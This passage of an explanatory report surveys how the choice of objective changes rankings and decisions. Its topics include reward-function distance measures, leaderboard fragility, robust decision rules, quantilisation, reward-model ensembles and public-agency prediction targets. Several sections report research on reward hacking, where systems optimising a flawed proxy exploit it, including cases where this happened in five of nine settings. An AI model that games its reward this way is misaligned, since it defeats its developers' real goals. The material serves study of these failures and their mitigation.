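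Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the reward functions directly. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other would not work, since doubling every reward or adding potential shaping changes the numbers but not the best policies. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first converts the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a into a standard form,

R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γm.

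M(s) is the average reward for leaving s by a random action to a random state, and m is the average of M over all states. Raising the potential of s by one point lowers the reward for leaving it, but it lowers M(s) too, so the shaping cancels out. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

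The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for exact opposites. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22.

Gleave and colleagues proved that if a developer uses the best policy for reward B when A is the true reward, the value lost is at most

16K‖A‖D/(1 − γ).

‖A‖ is the typical size of the rewards in A, and K is large when the chosen transitions rarely include those the policies make. The possible loss shrinks to zero as the distance D does, but the bound can be very loose. With 32 states, 4 actions and evenly spread transitions, K may be as high as 32² × 4 = 4,096. If γ is 0.95 and every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 40 points, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.00003.

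EPIC also compares rewards on transitions that can never happen in the training environment. Gleave and colleagues intended this because such transitions may become possible later. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this can make EPIC's results unreliable, because a learned reward can be inaccurate outside its training data.

#### A measure tied to one environment

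*STARC* (Skalse et al., 2023) develops a family of distances between reward functions that takes account of how the environment works. Like EPIC, these distances ignore differences in scale and shaping. They also ignore how an action's reward varies across outcomes if its expected value is the same, because that variation cannot affect any decision. For example, STARC treats a reward function that gives an action 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise as equal to one that always gives it 5. The distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

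STARC's guarantee covers any change of policy that the second reward function scores as no worse. By the first reward function, the loss from such a change is at most

U × (value of best policy − value of worst policy) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. Skalse and colleagues also proved a lower limit of the same form with a smaller constant. For some such change of policy, the loss is at least that large. A small distance is therefore both enough to prevent a large loss and necessary to rule one out.

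Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance between rewards could guarantee a minimum loss in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same, so no choice of policy loses any reward. STARC avoids this problem because it applies to one environment at a time, and in an environment like this it would treat all rewards as equivalent. A developer therefore has to measure the distance again whenever the environment changes.

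Skalse and colleagues tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small simulated environments. STARC's correlation with actual regret was 0.86, and EPIC's was 0.78. The measures were themselves sensitive to specification. When the researchers kept EPIC's first step but changed how they calculated size and distance, the correlation fell to 0.05. Estimates are also unreliable in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance was zero. The estimates still put four alternative rewards in the expected order of similarity, so they were more useful for ranking than as absolute values.

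A chatbot's reward model scores one complete answer, so shaping can only add the same constant to the score of every answer to a given prompt. A developer can therefore subtract each model's average score for each prompt and correlate the two models' remaining scores. Like any correlation across all cases, this one can be high even if the two models give their highest scores to different answers.

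### Testing every combination of choices

Designers who change one choice at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) adapts multiverse analysis, which psychologists developed after many published findings in their field failed to replicate. The analyst lists every decision and its options, then runs the analysis for every combination of options, or "universe". The results show how much the outcome varies and which decisions cause the variation.

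Simson and colleagues used American census data to predict whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. They varied nine design decisions, such as whether to exclude race as an input, how to group ages and where to set the cutoff, which gave 61,440 combinations. None of the nine changed the label, but a designer could add the choice of label as a tenth decision. With three possible labels, there would be 184,320 combinations.

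They also varied how an evaluator tests a finished model, by changing which people to include and whether to compare racial groups separately or combine all minorities, which gave 28 ways of testing each model. They measured unfairness as the larger of two gaps between groups, in the share of true cases the model finds and in the share of false alarms. Suppose, for example, that a model finds 80% of true cases in the majority group, 78% among all minorities combined and 60% in one small minority. The gap in true cases found is 2 points if minorities are combined and at least 20 if groups are compared separately.

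Simson and colleagues found that the same model could get vastly different fairness scores depending on how it was tested. They warn that a dishonest developer could try many tests and publish only the most flattering score, much as a researcher can try many analyses until one gives a significant result. Reporting the full range of scores makes this harder, unless the developer also chose the tests to suit the model.

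### Removing the most influential data

A ranking can also depend on very few records, even with the specification fixed. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied leaderboards that fit the Bradley–Terry model to people's choices between two language models' answers. They looked for the smallest share of votes whose removal would change the leader.

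Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long. They then remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead and fit the ranking again. They report only reversals that appear in the second fit. This method can miss some influential sets, so a ranking that passes the test may still be fragile.

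| Dataset | Records removed to change first place | Share of all records |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, collected when two versions of GPT-4 led the ranking, the two influential votes were losses by the second-placed version to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A rule for removing odd-looking votes could therefore have decided first place. MT-bench was much more robust, perhaps because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully designed questions.

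This is a worst-case test. Removing two votes at random from Chatbot Arena would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the two versions were nearly tied, and Huang and colleagues find that rankings are more fragile when the scores are close. Ordinary confidence intervals do not always reveal this fragility. In some of the leaderboards, one model held first place alone even after allowing for sampling error, but lost that status when the researchers dropped a small share of the votes.

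### Whether changed scores change decisions

A different score matters less if decision-makers pay little attention to it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle. The researchers built two models to predict whether each applicant would be admitted, one trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate, but they put 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each application.

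Among the applicants the models disagreed about, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect did not grow consistently as the two scores moved further apart. Lee and colleagues conclude that they can rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore does not exclude an effect that applicants would care about.

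The experiment cannot show whether the officers gave the scores little weight or relied on them but ignored modest differences. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and never used it as a cutoff. Lee and colleagues cite a study of criminal sentencing in Virginia in which higher risk scores did lead to longer sentences. Where software selects people automatically, as it did for patients above the hospital's 97th percentile, a change in score directly affects who is selected.

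The two admissions models had the same target and differed only in their training data. Changing the target might affect officers' decisions more, because it can raise or lower the scores of a whole group of applicants together. An agency can test this with the same design by randomly choosing which of two defensible targets produces the score staff see.

### Deciding which specifications to include

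These measures depend on which specifications are listed. Adding a specification never lowers the ambiguity, so a critic can inflate the figure by adding weak targets, and a designer can keep it low by listing several versions of the same target. Suppose the hospital in the five-patient example limits cost to 60% of the weight because spending understates some people's needs. Patient Q then never gets a place, and the ambiguity falls from 60% to 40%.

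Tests of validity can shorten the list of targets, but people will still disagree about what remains, which is a good reason to distrust a single headline figure. Measuring sensitivity can still be worthwhile, because a designer who publishes the results for each specification lets readers remove the targets they reject and see what changes. It also helps to report how often each case is selected, because multi-target ambiguity counts a patient who loses a place under 1% of the weightings the same as one who loses it under half of them, though the first has a much stronger claim to the place.

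### Finding out how common reversals are

Another objection is that the published evidence may be unrepresentative, because a paper is more likely to attract attention if a small change reverses a ranking than if nothing happens. Watson-Daniels and colleagues, for example, used health data that became well known because the choice of label had mattered so much. Their results show that the choice of target can matter more than the choice of model, but they are a poor guide to how often it does.

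Testing a set of systems in the same way and publishing every result gives better evidence. Huang and colleagues did this on a small scale, with nine datasets. Removing less than 1% of the records changed first place in six of them, and removing between 1.67% and 2.74% changed it in the other three. They chose the datasets themselves, so these proportions may not be typical. A government could do the same for targets by requiring its agencies to run the comparison on every ranking tool they use, including tools that nobody suspects have a problem.

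## Whether a robust objective exists

An agency whose decisions depend heavily on the choice of target can look for a policy that does well whichever target is right. In the strongest sense, a robust policy is the best available under every specification. In a weaker sense, its regret is always small, meaning that it does nearly as well as the best policy under each specification. People also call a policy robust if its worst result is better than any other policy's worst result, even if it is far from the best under every specification.

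Suppose designers can defend two specifications, S1 and S2, and have three policies to choose from. Higher scores are better.

| Policy | Score under S1 | Score under S2 | Lowest score | Regret under S1 | Regret under S2 | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

No policy is best under both specifications. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, writes that nearly everybody would drop an option if another did at least as well in every case and better in some. That removes nothing here, and Manski sees "no clearly best way" to choose among the options that remain. Two common rules are maximin, which chooses the policy π that achieves

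max over π of [min over s of J_s(π)],

and minimax regret, which chooses the policy that achieves

min over π of [max over s of (max over π′ of J_s(π′) − J_s(π))].

J_s(π) is the score of policy π under specification s. B is the maximin choice because it has the highest number in the "lowest score" column, while A is the minimax regret choice because it has the lowest number in the last column.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer minimax regret when a user cannot state a reward function precisely. Maximin ranks policies by their lowest score, even if that score comes from a reward function under which no policy could do well. Minimax regret counts a low score against a policy only if another policy would have done better. If the chosen policy's highest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any reward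 function in the set. When δ is small, the policy is nearly the best under all of them. In the example, δ is 3, half of the best available score under S2, so A is hardly robust in that sense.

### How units and extra options change the answer

Both rules compare scores across specifications, so their results depend on the units. If S2 was a mark out of ten, converting it to a percentage multiplies every S2 score by ten. The lowest scores are then 10 for A, 6 for B and 3 for C, so maximin picks A. The highest regrets are 30, 10 and 7, so minimax regret picks C. Both results differ from those before the conversion, even though the policies are the same.

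Adding a constant can also change which option a rule picks. If every S2 score rises by 10, maximin switches from B to A, while all the regrets stay the same. Designers could instead divide each score by the best score available under the same specification. Both rules then pick B, whose lowest share of the best is 60%, compared with 50% for A and 30% for C. But these shares depend on where zero falls on each scale, and adding 10 to every S2 score would make A win by this method too.

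Another weakness of minimax regret is that its choice between two options can depend on a third. Economists have recognised this since Leonard Savage's work on the rule in 1951, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022). Suppose the designers of the original example consider a fourth policy, D, which scores 0 under S1 and 9 under S2. The best available S2 score rises from 6 to 9, so A's highest regret rises from 3 to 6 while B's stays at 4. The rule now picks B instead of A, even though D has the highest regret of all, at 10. Maximin does not have this problem, because a new option leaves the lowest scores of the others unchanged. Minimax regret still has a principled defence, since the economist Jörg Stoye listed eight axioms that together imply it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on Stoye's work to extend the rule to decisions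 made in stages.

A designer who wants a robust policy has to choose a rule, a scale for each specification and a list of options, and any of these choices can change the result.

Sometimes a little more information removes the need for such a rule. Suppose the designers agree that the right objective is a weighted average of S1 and S2, in the original units, but disagree about the weights. A is the best policy if S1 has more than a third of the weight, B if it has between a quarter and a third, and C if it has less than a quarter. If everybody accepts that S1 deserves at least half, A is best under every weighting still in dispute. Regan and Boutilier use this idea to decide what to ask a user. Their system asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reward for an action in a particular state is at least b, and favors questions whose answers are most likely to reduce regret. They report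 that it can find optimal or nearly optimal policies while much of the reward function remains very imprecise.

### Targets that are always safe to improve

A designer might hope for a target so well chosen that no improvement on it could ever lower the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that such targets are almost impossible to find. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

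J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises expected return under one while lowering it under the other. Its main theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it rank all its policies in the same order. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The set of all policies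 that depend only on the current state meets this condition. So does the set of all such policies that come within a fixed margin of the best, so the result still holds when bad policies are excluded.

A simplified case shows why the condition is so demanding. Suppose three policies earn 10, 6 and 0 under one reward function, and 10, 3 and 0 under another. Both functions rank the policies in the same order. Now add a policy that tosses a coin at the start and follows either the best or the worst of the three. It earns 5 on average under both functions, so it ranks below the middle policy under the first function and above it under the second. To prevent such reversals whatever the coin's odds, the two functions would have to place the middle policy at the same fraction of the distance between worst and best.

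#### Finite sets of policies

The theorem does not cover finite lists of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward function and any finite list of policies, there is a different, non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with the first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this result, which holds only if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on a single line.

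Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values at 1, 1.5 and 2 when clean. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, a simpler target of one point per clean room is unhackable, because any two clean rooms are worth more to the owner than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the target is hackable, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms together.

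Even with the original values, the simple target becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. If the robot always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom one time in ten, its work scores 1.1 on the simple target and is worth 1.15 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen scores lower, at 1, but is worth more, at 2.

#### What the theorem leaves open

Two reward functions can be hackable and still have the same best policy, as in the example with 10, 6 and 0. The theorem therefore does not rule out a policy that is best, or nearly best, under several specifications. It also does not show how large a reversal would be or how likely training is to produce one. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Alexander Pan and others in which optimising a flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings.

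They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even when the proxy reward falls and the true reward rises, so a reward for washing dishes is hackable because some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive", because only rescaled versions of the true reward satisfy it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to just two policies, a trusted reference policy and the best policy for a repaired reward function. The paper proves that the repaired and true rewards are unhackable for those two policies. This is much weaker than a guarantee for all policies, but it covers the comparison a developer faces when deciding whether to replace the reference policy.

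### One predictor for many losses

Robustness to the choice of loss is easier to achieve. Designers normally pick a loss before training, and a model trained for one loss can be useless for another. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) showed that a single model can serve a family of losses, including losses nobody had thought of when it was trained.

One approach is to predict probabilities first and choose an action later. Suppose a model gives a person a 20% chance of having an infectious disease. If missing a case is as bad as a false alarm, the person should isolate only when the chance is above 50%, so they don't need to. If the person works in a nursing home and missing a case is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and the same prediction means they should isolate.

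With true probabilities this would always work, but no model learns them exactly. An omnipredictor is a model f that comes close enough for the purpose. For every loss ℓ in the family, there is a simple rule k that turns predictions into actions, such that

E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε.

Here y is the outcome, C is a class of rival models and ε is a small error. With the right k, the omnipredictor does almost as well as the best rival, even one trained for that particular loss.

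Gopalan and colleagues obtained such a model through multicalibration, an idea from fairness research. A calibrated model's 20% predictions come true 20% of the time. A multicalibrated model is also approximately calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. Gopalan and colleagues proved that multicalibration is enough for all convex losses that meet a mild smoothness condition. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that needs less than full multicalibration and also covers non-convex losses. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) continues this research for yes-or-no outcomes and bounded losses.

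These guarantees hold only for a fixed label. An omnipredictor of medical spending works for any loss in its family that is defined on spending, but no rule applied to its predictions will recover illness that spending doesn't reflect. It also only postpones the choice of loss. In the earlier example, patient X has a 40% chance of costing $100,000 and will otherwise cost nothing. An omnipredictor could supply both the mean and the median cost, but the hospital would still have to decide which to rank by.

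### Optimising less

If no target is safe to optimise without limit, a developer can limit how strongly the system optimises it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called quantilisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The developer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by how well they score on the target. The system then picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution.

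A quantiliser samples at random from the top fraction q of actions in a base distribution, ranked by score. Any action is then at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected damage is at most 1/q times as high. Suppose the base distribution is human actions, and one in 10,000 does hidden damage worth 1,000 points, for an expected damage of 0.1 points. A quantiliser that samples from the top 10% causes at most 1 point of damage on average, while a system that always takes the highest-scoring action could cause 1,000 points every time. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because it makes any answer at most n times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw.

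Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes the trade-off. Suppose the target never understates an action's value and overstates the value of human actions by at most k on average. Then the quantiliser's true expected value is at least its average score on the target minus k/q. In this invented example, k is 2 and the scores of human actions are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 15.

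| Share of actions the system picks from | Average score on the target | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| All (pure imitation) | 50 | 48 |
| Top half | 62 | 58 |
| Top 10% | 76 | 56 |
| Top 1% | 90 | −110 |

Mild selection gives the best guarantee but a much lower score on the target. If the target turns out to be accurate, a developer who chose the top half instead of the top 1% has given up 28 points without any benefit.

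The guarantee also disappears if the target can understate value without limit as well as overstate it, and Carey proved that only pure imitation then has one. In his experiments with two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, quantilisers beat systems trained to maximise the flawed target in all three. They did substantially better than imitation in one control task, but somewhat worse in the other and in the pinball game, which was the only one of the three where the theory provides a guarantee.

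Choosing the base distribution is also part of the specification, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trustworthy one would come from. MIRI adds that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

#### Penalties and short horizons

The RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model limits optimisation in a similar way. If all the scores for a prompt lie within one point of each other, the ideal policy makes no answer more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the starting model. That limit is about 7 times for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 times for β = 0.1, so a weak penalty does little to limit optimisation. According to *PIRA* (2025), constraints of this kind limit reward hacking but often leave some of a model's potential unused.

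*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more pessimistic about limiting the amount of optimisation. It expects "a significant performance cost", because the limit weakens all of a system's planning, and does not consider the method worth the lost performance. It is more favourable to shortening the horizon, and cites work by Sebastian Farquhar and others, who trained language-model agents on an overseer's approval of each step and ignored later outcomes. This can prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, without reducing performance over short horizons. But it makes the overseer's judgement part of the target.

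### Training on several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three common methods: take the mean, take the lowest score, or reduce the mean when the models disagree. Suppose three models score one answer 9, 9 and 3, and all three score another answer 6. The first answer wins on the mean, 7 to 6, but the second wins on the lowest score, 6 to 3. If the developer subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, the first answer, whose variance is 8, wins only if λ is below one-eighth.

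Taking the lowest score is maximin applied to reward models, so it has the same problem with constants. Comparisons do not determine the constant in a model's scores, so if one model's scores all happened to be low, the minimum would always be that model's score. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) deals with this by adjusting each model's scores for a prompt before taking the minimum. The adjustment uses the model's scores on answers outside its own training data.

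How much an ensemble of reward models helps depends on whether its members make different mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if every reward model is an unbiased estimate of the true reward, the policy trained on n of them approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n. A developer would need about four times as many models to halve the remaining gap.

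Shared mistakes do not average out. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their mean is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

times that of a single model. With four models, this is 50% if the errors are independent and 79% if ρ is 0.5. With ρ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of models could not bring it below 71%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes evidence that ensembles hold up better when their members differ from the first stage of training, and not only in the final stage. Even those ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking, because some failures are common to every member.

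Most such ensembles contain several estimates of the same target. If all the members learn from ratings people gave before seeing an answer's consequences, their agreement is no evidence of how people would have rated the answer afterwards. To guard against a poor choice of target, a developer would have to train the members on different labels and then decide how to combine their estimates.

### Publishing the target and leaving disputed cases to people

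No theorem determines which specifications belong on the list, so some of the answer has to come from how an agency makes and defends its choice. A first step is to publish the target. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* calls design choices that determine outcomes across many cases "invisible policymaking", because American agencies can make them without the public notice and comment that administrative law requires. It argues that some of these choices may need to go through formal rulemaking.

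If an agency publishes how a score works, people may try to manipulate it, which is one form of Goodhart's law. But the agency can disclose what the score predicts without disclosing every input. For example, the IRS could announce whether it ranks returns by overclaimed credits or by all unpaid tax and still keep its formula secret.

The people affected can also notice problems that designers miss. A patient group objected to the five-year cap in Britain's liver score three years before the scheme began, but the service kept the cap. Wider consultation still leaves the problem of aggregation, because Arrow's theorem applies to any rule for combining people's rankings.

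An agency can also let software decide only the stable cases. In the earlier example of five patients and two places, patient P would get a place automatically and patient T would not. Staff would decide which of Q, R and S gets the second place. There is some reason to trust them with this. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) describe a theory in which caseworkers and triage nurses override official priorities when somebody else would benefit more. But staff apply their own specifications, which may be harder to examine than a formula.

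The agency could instead hold a lottery among the disputed cases. If it drew the weight on cost at random, Q and R would each have a 35% chance of the place and S a 30% chance. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, recommend considering partial lotteries for scarce resources such as college places and research grants, with a minimum standard for entry. They argue that institutions using a lottery are being honest about how poorly anyone can predict success. They would not use one to set bail, where equal treatment matters more.

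### Predictive models and rules written by hand

Wang and colleagues go further and question whether agencies should use such models at all. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples in a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight in detail, including Allegheny County's child-welfare tool and Optum's ImpactPro, which predicts medical costs.

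"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections, including that the target does not match the construct it is meant to measure, that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, that people's lives are hard to predict, and that a proper appeals process would use up much of the promised savings. It reports concrete or partial evidence for every objection in all eight systems it examines. The 2023 draft concludes that predictive optimisation is "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to justify each system before using it. In the abstract of the 2024 version, the claim is instead that these concerns "cause it to fail on its own terms".

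The evidence for several of the eight systems is mostly partial or circumstantial, which Wang and colleagues attribute to secretive developers and a lack of research. They chose these systems partly because their consequences are severe, and they accept that a travel agency needs much less justification to predict who will book a holiday. The argument is strongest for public agencies that impose burdens on people who cannot go elsewhere.

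Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, had already argued that researchers should compare these models with what agencies would otherwise use. In American social policy, this is usually a set of rules written by hand, which they call categorical prioritisation. Officials choose which attributes count, turn measures such as income into categories, and decide which categories come first. Johnson and Zhang studied waiting lists for housing vouchers and formulas for funding schools. These rules also contain labels, thresholds and weights that officials may never have tested. A well-organised group can lobby for its own category.

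Wang and colleagues accept much of this description but think agencies could fix the faults. Officials can test hand-written rules, and simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning. Wang and colleagues cite the early distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. A model might have ranked people by their risk of death, but officials instead used broad categories such as age and occupation, and put health workers near the front partly to recognise the danger they had faced. People could understand the rules, argue about them and estimate when their turn would come.

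That example favours rules that people can follow, but it does not show that those rules are less sensitive to specification. Moving an age limit from 65 to 70 changes who is vaccinated first, just as a new label changes who gets a nurse. An agency can measure the sensitivity of rules and models in the same way. *A Baseline that Matters* compares existing rules with a range of nearly optimal models instead of a single one.
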